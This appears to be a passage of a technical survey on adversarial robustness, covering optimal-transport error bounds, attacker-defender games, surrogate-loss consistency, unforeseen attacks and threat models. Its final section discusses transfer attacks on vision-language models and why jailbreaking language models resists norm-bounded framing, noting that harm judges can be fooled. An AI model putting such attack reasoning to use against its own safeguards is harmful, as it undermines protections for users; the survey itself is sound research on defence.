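Suppose the minus images are normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the plus images are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The attacker moves every minus image right by ε and every plus image left by ε, so the means become −2 + ε and 2 − ε. The best classifier for the shifted distributions has its threshold at 0, and its error is Φ(ε − 2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

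That threshold is also the best choice if the classifier must be chosen before the attack. With a threshold at 0, an attacker can cause an error on a minus image only if the image starts above −ε, which has probability Φ(−(2 − ε)). The same holds for plus images by symmetry. Every classifier has at least this error under the attack, and the threshold at 0 has at most this error under any attack, so the attack and the threshold are both optimal.

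| Budget ε | Means after the attack | D | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 and 2 | 95.4% | 2.3% |
| 1 | −1 and 1 | 68.3% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 0% | 50% |

The error is above zero even without an attacker because the classes overlap. For budgets above 2, the error stays at 50%, which a classifier can always achieve by giving every image the same label.

Bhagoji and colleagues proved a similar result for Gaussian classes in any number of dimensions, as long as both classes have the same covariance. A linear classifier is optimal, and so is an attack that adds the same vector to every point in a class.

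They also applied the result to a learner that has to estimate the class means from n images. If the learner's prior over the means is Gaussian, it predicts that the next image also comes from one of two Gaussian classes, so the same formula gives the lowest expected error that any learning method can achieve. This closed the gap of a factor of log d between Schmidt and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on sample size.

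### Bounds for real images

For a finite sample, D can be computed exactly by solving a matching problem with standard software. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, computed all four million distances between them, and found the largest matching among the pairs within 2ε. They did this for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST (the digits 3 and 7), CIFAR-10 (cats and horses), and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

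They then compared the bounds with the errors of adversarially trained networks under PGD. Under ℓ2 attacks, the networks had higher errors than the bound, and the gap grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. PGD may miss some adversarial examples, so the true gaps are at least as large as the measured ones.

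Under ℓ∞ attacks, the bound is almost always zero. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it becomes substantial only at a budget of 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. On CIFAR-10, it stays at zero up to a budget of about 0.2 (51/255), more than six times the usual 8/255. Every cat in the sample therefore differs from every horse by about 0.4 or more in at least one colour value.

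### More than two classes

In *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) extended the theory to any number of classes. The best classifier picks the class with the most probability at each point, so its accuracy is the sum of these largest probabilities over all points. The attacker tries to reduce this sum by moving images from several classes to the same place.

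For a finite sample this is a linear program. Call a set of images with different labels a group if some point lies within ε of all of them. A single image also counts as a group. The attacker gives each group G a weight w_G ≥ 0, so that the weights of all the groups containing an image add up to that image's probability. Each image in G then sends an amount w_G of its probability to the group's common point. If G has k images, k·w_G arrives there, and the classifier can be right about only w_G of it. The lowest possible error is therefore

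1 − min Σ w_G.

With a larger budget, the best attack can be to merge images in smaller groups. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three classes and six equally likely images. Three of the images, one from each class, form a triangle with sides of length 1. Each of them also has a partner from another class about 2.02 away, outside the triangle. For budgets between 0.58 and 1.01, the best attack moves the three inner images to one point and leaves the outer three in place. The best classifier then gets four of the six images right, so the error is 1/3. Just above 1.01, the attacker does better by merging each inner image with its outer partner, which raises the error to 1/2.

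Ten classes of 100 images each can form up to about 10²⁰ groups. García Trillos and colleagues therefore consider only groups of two or three images, which leaves at most about 120 million, and far fewer when the budget is small. This restriction can only weaken the attacker, so the result is still a valid lower bound for the sample. They also prove that the bound drops only slightly if the excluded larger groups have little weight in the best attack. For example, if groups of three have a total weight of 0.01 in the best attack and it uses no larger groups, considering only pairs lowers the bound by at most half a percentage point.

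They computed bounds for samples of this size from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Allowing groups of three instead of only pairs made almost no difference as long as the lowest possible error was below 30%. In a smaller test with four classes of 50 images, they could also solve the full problem, and pairs alone gave the exact answer in nearly all cases where the lowest possible error was up to 30%. García Trillos and colleagues suggest using such bounds to choose a training budget, since this takes much less computation than training a network for every candidate. They consider a budget too large if it makes a 20% error unavoidable.

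### What the gap to trained networks means

The leading network on RobustBench misclassifies about 26% of CIFAR-10 test images under attack at 8/255. Bhagoji and colleagues report similar results for other pairs of classes. If no two images from different classes can be perturbed into the same image, no larger group can be either, so the lowest possible error on such a sample at this budget is zero.

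An error bound of zero on the sample doesn't show that a network could reach zero error on new photographs. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest sampled image achieves the bound on the sample. If all images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, a perturbed image is still closer to its original than to any image from another class. But this classifier has only memorised the sample and is poor at recognising new photographs.

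A bound of zero on a sample can also hide a large unavoidable error in the population. Suppose two classes have exactly the same distribution, independent standard normal noise in 3,072 dimensions. No classifier can do better than 50% accuracy, even without an attacker. But in a sample of 2,000 images per class, the closest pair from different classes would be more than 70 apart in ℓ2 distance, so the bound would be zero for every ℓ2 budget up to 35. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) raises the same concern. It also reports bounds for a smoother distribution, which replaces each image with a small Gaussian cloud centred on it. These bounds depend on the width of the clouds, and nobody knows what width would match real photographs.

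The lowest possible error on a sample is, on average, below the lowest possible error on the population. A high bound on the sample is therefore good evidence that the perturbation budget is too large, but a bound of zero gives little information about new images.

Even if a perfect robust classifier exists for the population, finding it may be infeasible. Bhagoji and colleagues cite Bubeck and colleagues, who constructed tasks where no efficient algorithm in a broad class can learn a robust classifier. The gap between 26% and zero could come from too few training images, the network's design, the training method, or a population bound that is higher than the sample suggests.

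### Does it matter who moves first?

Adversarial risk describes a game in which the defender commits to a classifier and the attacker responds. With two classes and no restriction on the classifier, the defender would do no better if the attacker had to commit first. The attacker chooses which images to merge using only the distances between them, so the same attack works against every classifier. An attacker who moves first can still guarantee an error of at least (1 − D)/2, and a defender who moves first can keep the error at that level or arbitrarily close to it.

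Pydi and Jog proved that in Euclidean space this game also has an exact Nash equilibrium in which neither side has to randomise. An earlier proof that no equilibrium exists assumed a different attacker, who is penalised for perturbing images instead of being held to a fixed limit.

For more general spaces, their proof requires every two points to have a midpoint. Without midpoints, the matching formula can fail. For example, if all distinct points are exactly 1 apart and ε = 1/2, every pair of points is within 2ε, so the formula gives an error of 50%. But the ball around each point contains only that point, so the attacker can't move anything. Images with ordinary pixel norms don't have this problem, because the average of two images is also an image. In general spaces with midpoints, an exact equilibrium may not exist, but there are always choices from which neither side could gain more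 than an arbitrarily small amount by switching.

### When random classifiers help

The order of moves matters when the defender has only a few classifiers to choose from. Suppose a plus image lies at 0, the budget is 1, and the defender has two networks. The first is wrong only at 1, and the second only at −1. If the defender commits to a network first, the attacker moves the image to the point where that network is wrong, and the error is 100%. If the attacker must choose a single point first, the defender picks a network that is correct there, and the error is zero.

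Randomising removes this difference. If the defender chooses a network by coin flip after receiving the image, the attacker can fool only one of them, and the error is 50%. If the attacker moves first and chooses between 1 and −1 by coin flip, the error is again 50% whichever network the defender uses. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) that the difference disappears much more generally once both sides may randomise. The coin flip protects the defender only if the attacker can't predict it. An unrestricted defender wouldn't need it in this example, because they could use a classifier that answers "plus" everywhere between −1 and 1.

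With three or more classes, randomising can help even an unrestricted defender. Suppose three images from different classes form a triangle with sides of 1.9, and ε = 1 in Euclidean distance. An attacker can move any two of the images to their midpoint, but no single point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one image, because the balls around any two images overlap and each point in the overlap can have only one label. Its error is 2/3. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels in each overlap is right at least half the time on every image, so its error is 1/2.

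No classifier can do better than 1/2 here, because the attacker can send half of each image's probability to each of its two midpoints. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification…* (2023) describes the defender's problem as a separate linear program. The defender assigns each image a probability of being classified correctly under attack, and these probabilities must sum to at most 1 within any group of images the attacker can merge.

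With an ℓ∞ budget, this triangle can't occur, because three boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common point, but longer cycles can. Suppose five images from three classes form a ring in which only neighbours can be perturbed into the same image. The best fixed classifier protects two of the five, for an error of 60%, while the best randomised one has an error of 50%. With two classes, randomising gives no advantage, because the labels must alternate around each ring, so every ring has an even number of images.

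### Does training lead to the best classifier?

Training minimises a smooth surrogate loss in place of the error rate. With two classes, the network gives an image x a score f(x) and predicts "plus" if the score is positive. Its loss is φ(y·f(x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. Cross-entropy corresponds to φ(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)), which is convex. A surrogate is consistent if, for every sequence of classifiers whose average loss approaches its minimum, the error rate also approaches its own minimum.

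Without an attacker, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, as cross-entropy does. Meunier and colleagues proved in 2022 that no convex loss is consistent for every distribution once there is an attacker. In their counterexample, both classes are uniform on the ball of radius ε around the origin. The attacker can move every image to the origin, so the lowest possible error is 50%.

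Now suppose a classifier has a score of −1/n at the origin and 1/n everywhere else. The attacker moves the plus images to the origin, where the classifier answers "minus", and leaves the minus images where the classifier already answers "plus". The classifier is wrong every time, but its average loss is φ(−1/n), which approaches φ(0) as n grows. No classifier can have a lower average loss under attack than φ(0), because the attacker can send both classes to the origin, where a score of t gives an average loss of ½(φ(t) + φ(−t)), which is at least φ(0) for a convex φ. Training could therefore drive the loss to its minimum and still produce a classifier with the highest possible error under attack.

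A loss that stops rising for badly wrong answers avoids this. The margin loss

φ(t) = min(1, max(1 − t/ρ, 0))

never exceeds 1. In the counterexample, a classifier that confidently answers "plus" everywhere has an average margin loss of 1/2, while the classifier that is always wrong has a loss of 1. The price is that non-convex losses are usually harder to minimise.

The counterexample is very unusual. Frank showed that if the data have a density, common convex losses are consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. Two optimal classifiers count as the same if every classifier that agrees with both wherever they agree is also optimal. For the Gaussian classes with means −2 and 2, the best classifier is unique in this sense if ε is below 2. When ε is 2 or more, "always plus" and "always minus" are both optimal, and minimising cross-entropy no longer guarantees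 the lowest error. If the two classes have the same mean but different variances, these losses are consistent for every ε. In more than one dimension, nobody has a general method for checking uniqueness.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) also bounds how quickly the error falls as the loss approaches its minimum. For the margin loss, the error under attack exceeds its minimum by at most twice the amount by which the loss exceeds its own. A classifier whose loss is within 0.01 of the minimum is therefore within two percentage points of the lowest possible error. Convex losses have a similar guarantee if the worst attack leaves no point where the two classes are almost equally likely. All these results are for two classes and unrestricted classifiers, and they assume that the defender can compute the worst loss in each ball, which PGD only approximates.

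### Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Adversarially trained networks usually lose some accuracy on clean images. In 2018, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this loss can be unavoidable. Like the model of Tao and colleagues, theirs has one strong feature and many weak ones, but its strong feature equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise.

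Suppose p is 95% and there are 10,000 weak features, each with mean 0.03·y and standard deviation 1. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, the attacker can move the mean of every weak feature to −0.03·y, and the same classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

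No classifier can combine the two advantages. If a classifier's error on clean images is δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

δ·p/(1 − p),

which is 19δ here. An accuracy of 99% on clean images therefore limits accuracy under attack to 19%. The reason is that the weak features of an attacked plus image have the same distribution as those of a clean minus image. If the classifier correctly answers "plus" on the attacked image, it gives the same answer, wrongly, to a clean minus image with the same features. Only the strong feature distinguishes the two cases, and it makes the input at most 19 times as likely in one as in the other.

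Bhagoji and colleagues found the same conflict between Gaussian classes, and traced it to a mismatch between the shape of the data and the shape of the attacker's ball. Suppose every feature has standard deviation 1, one has mean 2·y, and 100 others have mean 0.2·y. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can erase all 100 weak features at once, so the best robust classifier ignores them:

| Classifier | Error on clean data | Error under attack |
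|---|---|---|
| Best for clean data | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Best under attack | 2.3% | 3.6% |

If the attacker's ball has the same shape as the spread of the data, for example an ℓ2 ball with this covariance, the same classifier is best for every budget and the conflict disappears.

The conflict also disappears if the classes are well separated. When all images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, D = 1 and some classifier makes no errors under attack. That classifier makes no errors on clean images either, since leaving an image unchanged is one of the attacker's options. Tsipras and colleagues' model doesn't satisfy this condition, because the strong feature has the wrong sign in 5% of cases and the attacker can make the weak features useless.

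The same reasoning limits the conflict when the classes do overlap. A classifier with the lowest possible error under attack has at most that error on clean images, so the unavoidable loss of clean accuracy is at most (1 − D)/2, or its equivalent for many classes. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, this limit is 5 percentage points, and the actual loss is 4.9. Bunzel found an average loss of 12 points on CIFAR-10. The data alone could explain that loss only if an error of at least 12% were unavoidable at 8/255, but the bounds computed from samples are zero. The best networks on RobustBench have also improved on clean images and under attack at the same time. These networks therefore probably lose most of their clean accuracy because of how people train them and how much data they use.

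## Which attacks lie outside the guarantees?

Every certificate and every robust accuracy figure covers a set of changes chosen in advance. The set can leave out changes that an attacker can make, so a classifier with the guarantee can still fail. It can also include changes that alter what an image shows, in which case a wrong answer counts as robust. The usual ℓp balls have both problems.

### From one attack to another

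In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) trained a small CIFAR-10 network against one attack, then measured its accuracy when the attacker could use either that attack or a new one on each image. They counted an image as correctly classified only if both attacks failed.

| Trained against | No attack | Same attack | Or ℓ∞, 12/255 | Or ℓ2, 1 | Or warping | Or recolouring |
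|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 66.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 47.5% |

Warping shifts parts of the picture by small, varying distances. The picture still shows the same thing, but accuracy falls to almost zero in both rows. Recolouring changes each colour in the same way wherever it appears. It has almost no effect on accuracy here, but on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, it lowered the accuracy of an ℓ2-trained network from 85.0% to 72.2%.

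Part of the drop to 6.4% comes from the size of the new attack. An ℓ∞ budget of 12/255 allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2.6, five times the length used in training. Warping is a better test of whether robustness carries over to a different kind of change.

Dai and colleagues also derived a bound on the damage. Let S be the set of perturbed images used in training and T a larger set that contains it. Let h(x) be the network's features for an image, and suppose the loss changes by at most c times the distance between two feature vectors. The original image belongs to S, so the worst loss in T exceeds the worst loss in S by at most the amount that the loss rises between the original and the worst image in T. Averaging over images gives

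risk under T − risk under S ≤ c·E[ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

The expectation on the right is called the variation of the features. The defender doesn't know T, so Dai and colleagues penalised the variation over S and hoped that the variation over T would fall with it. This raised accuracy under warping from 0.8% to 34.4% for the ℓ2-trained network and from 4.4% to 18.6% for the ℓ∞-trained one. The ℓ∞-trained network lost ten points of clean accuracy. When the attacker could choose among all the attacks in the table, neither network's accuracy was above 13%.

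In a neural network, the two variations need not rise or fall together. Across 315 saved networks for each training attack, adding an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 never increased the variation, but adding the ℓ∞ budget to the ℓ2 budget increased it by a factor of up to 16.

Robustness can also fail to extend to a larger budget in the same norm, as Bui and colleagues found with TRADES on MNIST. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10 networks each trained for one budget degrade substantially at other budgets. It proposes a single network that takes the expected budget as an extra input. When the expected budget was wrong, this network did better than one trained only for that expected budget.

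The choice of pretrained network also affects robustness to attacks not used in training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six datasets against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, and also tested them on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, ahead of the more popular attention-based networks.

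### Attacks that nobody trained for

A defender who knows about warping can train against it, as with other sets built from known transformations. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied attacks that the defender doesn't know about. They built attacks that add fog, snow or a striped texture, or that change the frequencies stored in a compressed JPEG file. The attacker adjusts the details of each effect to fool the network, such as the brightness and direction of randomly placed snowflakes. The flakes became fainter as the attack improved, and this light adversarial snow exposed more errors than heavy random snow.

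Their score for each attack is the network's total accuracy over six attack strengths, divided by the same total for networks trained against that attack, and multiplied by 100. The last column below gives the average score over six attacks not used in training: the four new ones, an ℓ1 attack and a warping attack. The networks classify photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

| ℓ∞ training budget | Accuracy without attack | Score under ℓ∞ | Score under unforeseen attacks |
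|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a small ℓ∞ budget helps against all kinds of attack, and a budget of 4/255 triples the unforeseen score. Between 8/255 and 16/255, the network gets worse at everything except resisting ℓ∞ attacks, so choosing the budget by the ℓ∞ score alone would make it too large. Training against ℓ2 attacks does somewhat better, but its best unforeseen score, 50.7, is only about half of what the specialists achieve.

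### When the true label changes

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the opposite failure, in which a small change alters what an image shows but the classifier's output stays the same. They chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large perturbations.

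Their automated attack takes an image of a digit and searches the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing slight shifts and rotations. It then moves the original towards that match as far as the budget allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the editor can fade ink from 1 to 0.6 and darken blank paper from 0 to 0.4, which is enough to erase part of one stroke and sketch another.

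Forty people then labelled the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label different from the original one.

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One tested network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated images, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the certificate. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of these images, and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, even on images like these where it should have changed.

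Networks with stronger defences did worse. On the automated images at 0.3 that people had labelled differently from the originals, an undefended network agreed with the people 33% of the time, while Mądry and colleagues' network never did. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but the pattern also held across a series of networks trained with increasing budgets. Even training budgets below 0.1 made a network more likely to miss a real change.

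Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to explain how such a network can have high accuracy. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals z/2 and determines the true label. A second feature equals z in 99% of the images in the dataset, but only because whoever collected the data left out unusual cases. A classifier that uses only the second feature is right 99% of the time, and no perturbation smaller than 1 can change its answer. But a perturbation slightly larger than 1/2 can reverse the sign of the first feature, which changes the true label. Similarly, in MNIST the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, even though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

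We can't detect this problem with the lower bounds from optimal transport, because they compare only images in the dataset. A budget can be far too large even when no two of those images are close enough for the attacker to merge. For the digits 3 and 7, Bhagoji and colleagues' bound stays close to zero until the budget reaches 0.5, yet people changed their answer on 88% of the handmade images at a budget of 0.4.

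Also training on shifted and rotated digits made the networks agree with people more often, but still less often than an undefended network did. The problem is much smaller for photographs at the usual perturbation budgets, although Bartoldson and colleagues found their invalid CIFAR-10 images with an attack designed to find errors rather than changes of meaning.

### Why pixel distance misjudges images

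No budget fixes both failures. Suppose the smallest change that alters an image's correct label has length 5, and a harmless change, such as a brighter background, has length 8. A budget below 5 excludes the harmless change, so the classifier may fail on it. Raising the budget to 8 includes that change, but it also requires the classifier to keep the same label after the length-5 change, when the correct label is different.

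ℓp norms produce such cases all the time. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same length, spread over the whole photograph, is imperceptible. The norm adds up the changes to the pixels but ignores how they are arranged, whereas people notice edges and shapes. The problem arises whenever the object is small, because covering it changes few pixels. They also cite a case in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like the pattern on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class.

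A distance without this flaw would always place two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification problem. With one labelled example of each class, it could be used to classify every image perfectly by giving each image the label of the nearest example.

One alternative is to measure the distance with a neural network, by comparing its internal representations of the two images. Dai and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks with a limit on such a perceptual distance had 71.6% accuracy on clean images, 67.5% under recolouring and 64.5% under warping, but only 28.7% under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. A stronger attack on the same kind of distance, with half the limit used in training, reduced its accuracy to 9.8%. The network that measures the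 distance can also have adversarial examples of its own.

### Measuring movement towards other classes

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a measure that depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. They call a direction u unsafe for an image x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Let g(x, u) be the distance to the point where that happens. The projected displacement of a perturbation δ is

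d(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(δ·u, 0) / g(x, u).

The product δ·u measures how far δ moves the image in the direction u. Dividing by g turns this into a fraction of the distance to the nearest label change in that direction.

Any perturbation that changes the true label has a projected displacement of at least 1. Its direction is unsafe, and the perturbation's length is at least g because the label must change somewhere along the way. A classifier can therefore be correct everywhere and keep its answer under every perturbation with a projected displacement below 1. These two goals can conflict when the allowed perturbations are defined by ℓp balls.

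Nobody knows where the true labels change, so the practical version estimates this from training data. It picks 50 representative images from every other class, treats the directions from x towards them as unsafe, and assumes the label changes halfway to each image. If one of these images is at distance 40 from x, a change of length 10 straight towards it scores 10/20, or 0.5. A change at right angles to that direction scores 0 for that image, however long the change is.

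The proof no longer applies to this version, because 50 images can't represent every way of turning a picture into, say, a pineapple. A pineapple painted where none of the 50 photographs has one might get a low score. The approximation does make computation easier, because the permitted set is an intersection of half-spaces and an attack can project onto it after each step, as PGD does with an ordinary ball.

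Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise, fog and compression, at five strengths each to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared the sizes of these corruptions with those of unsafe changes, which turn one photograph into another of a different class. Under ℓ∞ distance, many harmless corruptions were as large as the unsafe changes, so no limit could separate the two groups. Projected displacement separated most of them, about as well as DreamSim, a neural distance tuned on human judgements of similarity.

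The separation isn't perfect. In one example, four changes to a photograph of a rose hip all have an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. The change into a different class scores 3.16, noise scores 0.82 and stronger colour saturation scores 0.38. But motion blur, which leaves the fruit recognisable, scores 1.30, so a limit of 1 would exclude it.

They then tested six defended ImageNet networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget. Restricting the attack to perturbations that also had a projected displacement of at most 16/255, or about 0.06, raised the best network's accuracy from 25% to 32% and the weakest's from 4% to 17%. They ran AutoAttack and then projected its perturbations, so an attack designed for the new set would probably cause more errors. Even without allowing for that, label-changing perturbations explain only a small part of the best network's errors.

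### Do real attackers need small changes?

All these measures are meant to capture changes that a person would overlook or consider harmless. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned whether attackers would limit themselves to such changes. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to make the altered image indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

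Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or add a thick border to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer designs an image from scratch, so has no original to stay close to. Research papers often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars. That attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works under any lighting.

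To test a good defence against a less restricted attacker, Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background of each image given to Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, leaving the digit and a margin around it untouched. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused misclassification, in a median of six attempts and without access to the network's parameters. People can still read all these digits. Increasing the ℓp budget wouldn't solve the problem, because a ball large enough to include these changes would also include images of other digits.

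An attacker who can choose the starting image may not need to change it. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench gets 6.3% of ordinary test images wrong, so an attacker who submits them at random will find an error after about 16 attempts on average. This attacker reweights the data instead of moving it, and the W∞ ball doesn't allow that. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence which lowers clean accuracy should count as making a system less secure, unless its designers can show that the attack they prepared for is realistic.

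Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees in a separate passage. He argues that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between networks, as adversarial examples often are. On his view, the right balance between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack depends on how often attacks occur. The undefended CIFAR-10 network that Le and colleagues tested is 1.1 points more accurate on clean images than the RobustBench leader, but its accuracy under attack is 0%, compared with the leader's 73.7%. If every attack is of the type that RobustBench tests, the leader makes fewer errors overall once attacks exceed about 1.5% of inputs.

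### A minimum test

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that ℓp limits don't match real threats, but still defend research that uses them. They argue that a classifier that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, although resisting small perturbations doesn't imply resisting realistic attacks. The limits are also defined precisely enough that researchers can prove a defence wrong.

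The argument works when the realistic attacker can make every small perturbation and others too. The realistic ambiguity set then contains the W∞ ball, so the worst loss over it is at least as high. Someone who uploads an image file to a website can do this. But a person with spray paint can't adjust every pixel of a camera's image by 8/255, so a car's classifier could fail the small-perturbation test and still recognise every sign that person could spray-paint.

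Malware is a clearer exception, because an attacker has to keep the program working and so can't add noise to all of it. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared PGD, which perturbs every pixel of an image made from the file, with MalGuise, which edits the program while preserving what it does. Training against MalGuise gave no protection from PGD, and training against PGD didn't consistently help against MalGuise. A PGD training budget of 8/255 was no more reliable than one of 2/255.

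The test is also useful when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have only a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. A search for the worst case might find one much sooner.

After more than a decade of work, small perturbations of many CIFAR-10 images still fool even the leading network on RobustBench. Goodfellow and colleagues intended the ℓp problem as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions instead optimise the ℓp measure directly and don't seem to carry over. The results of Kang and colleagues partly contradict this, since moderate ℓ∞ training improved resistance to fog, snow and warping.

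### Models that read both images and text

A vision-language model uses a visual encoder to turn an image into numbers that a language model can use. Developers can harden the encoder against norm-bounded perturbations, or place a purifier in front of it that tries to remove them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examined what happens when several systems rely on similar defences. The attacker computes a perturbation on one system and applies it to another, without ever querying the second system or changing the text question.

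Such attacks transferred between systems with similarly hardened encoders or purifiers. When the hardened component alone was replaced, transfer was strong only if the old and new components were sensitive to the same perturbations, so sharing a language model isn't enough to explain it. Attacks transfer similarly between ordinary classifiers that learn the same fragile features. Hardening may still make the first successful attack harder to find, but an attacker who finds one can reuse it against other systems with the same type of defence.

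A norm ball isn't a sensible starting point for many attacks on language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog doesn't fool an image classifier, so a meaningful attack has to stay close to the original image. But if a language model should never give instructions for building a weapon, any input that produces them is a successful attack, whether or not it resembles an ordinary input. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution of inputs, and the worst expected loss is the loss on the single worst input.

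The loss is also hard to define, because it depends on judging whether an answer is harmful. Researchers often leave this judgment to another language model, which can make mistakes or be fooled. The worst text is hard to find too, because words can't change by small steps along a gradient. People still found better text attacks than automated searches did. The search is easier with image inputs, because pixel values can change in small steps, but harm is still hard to define.
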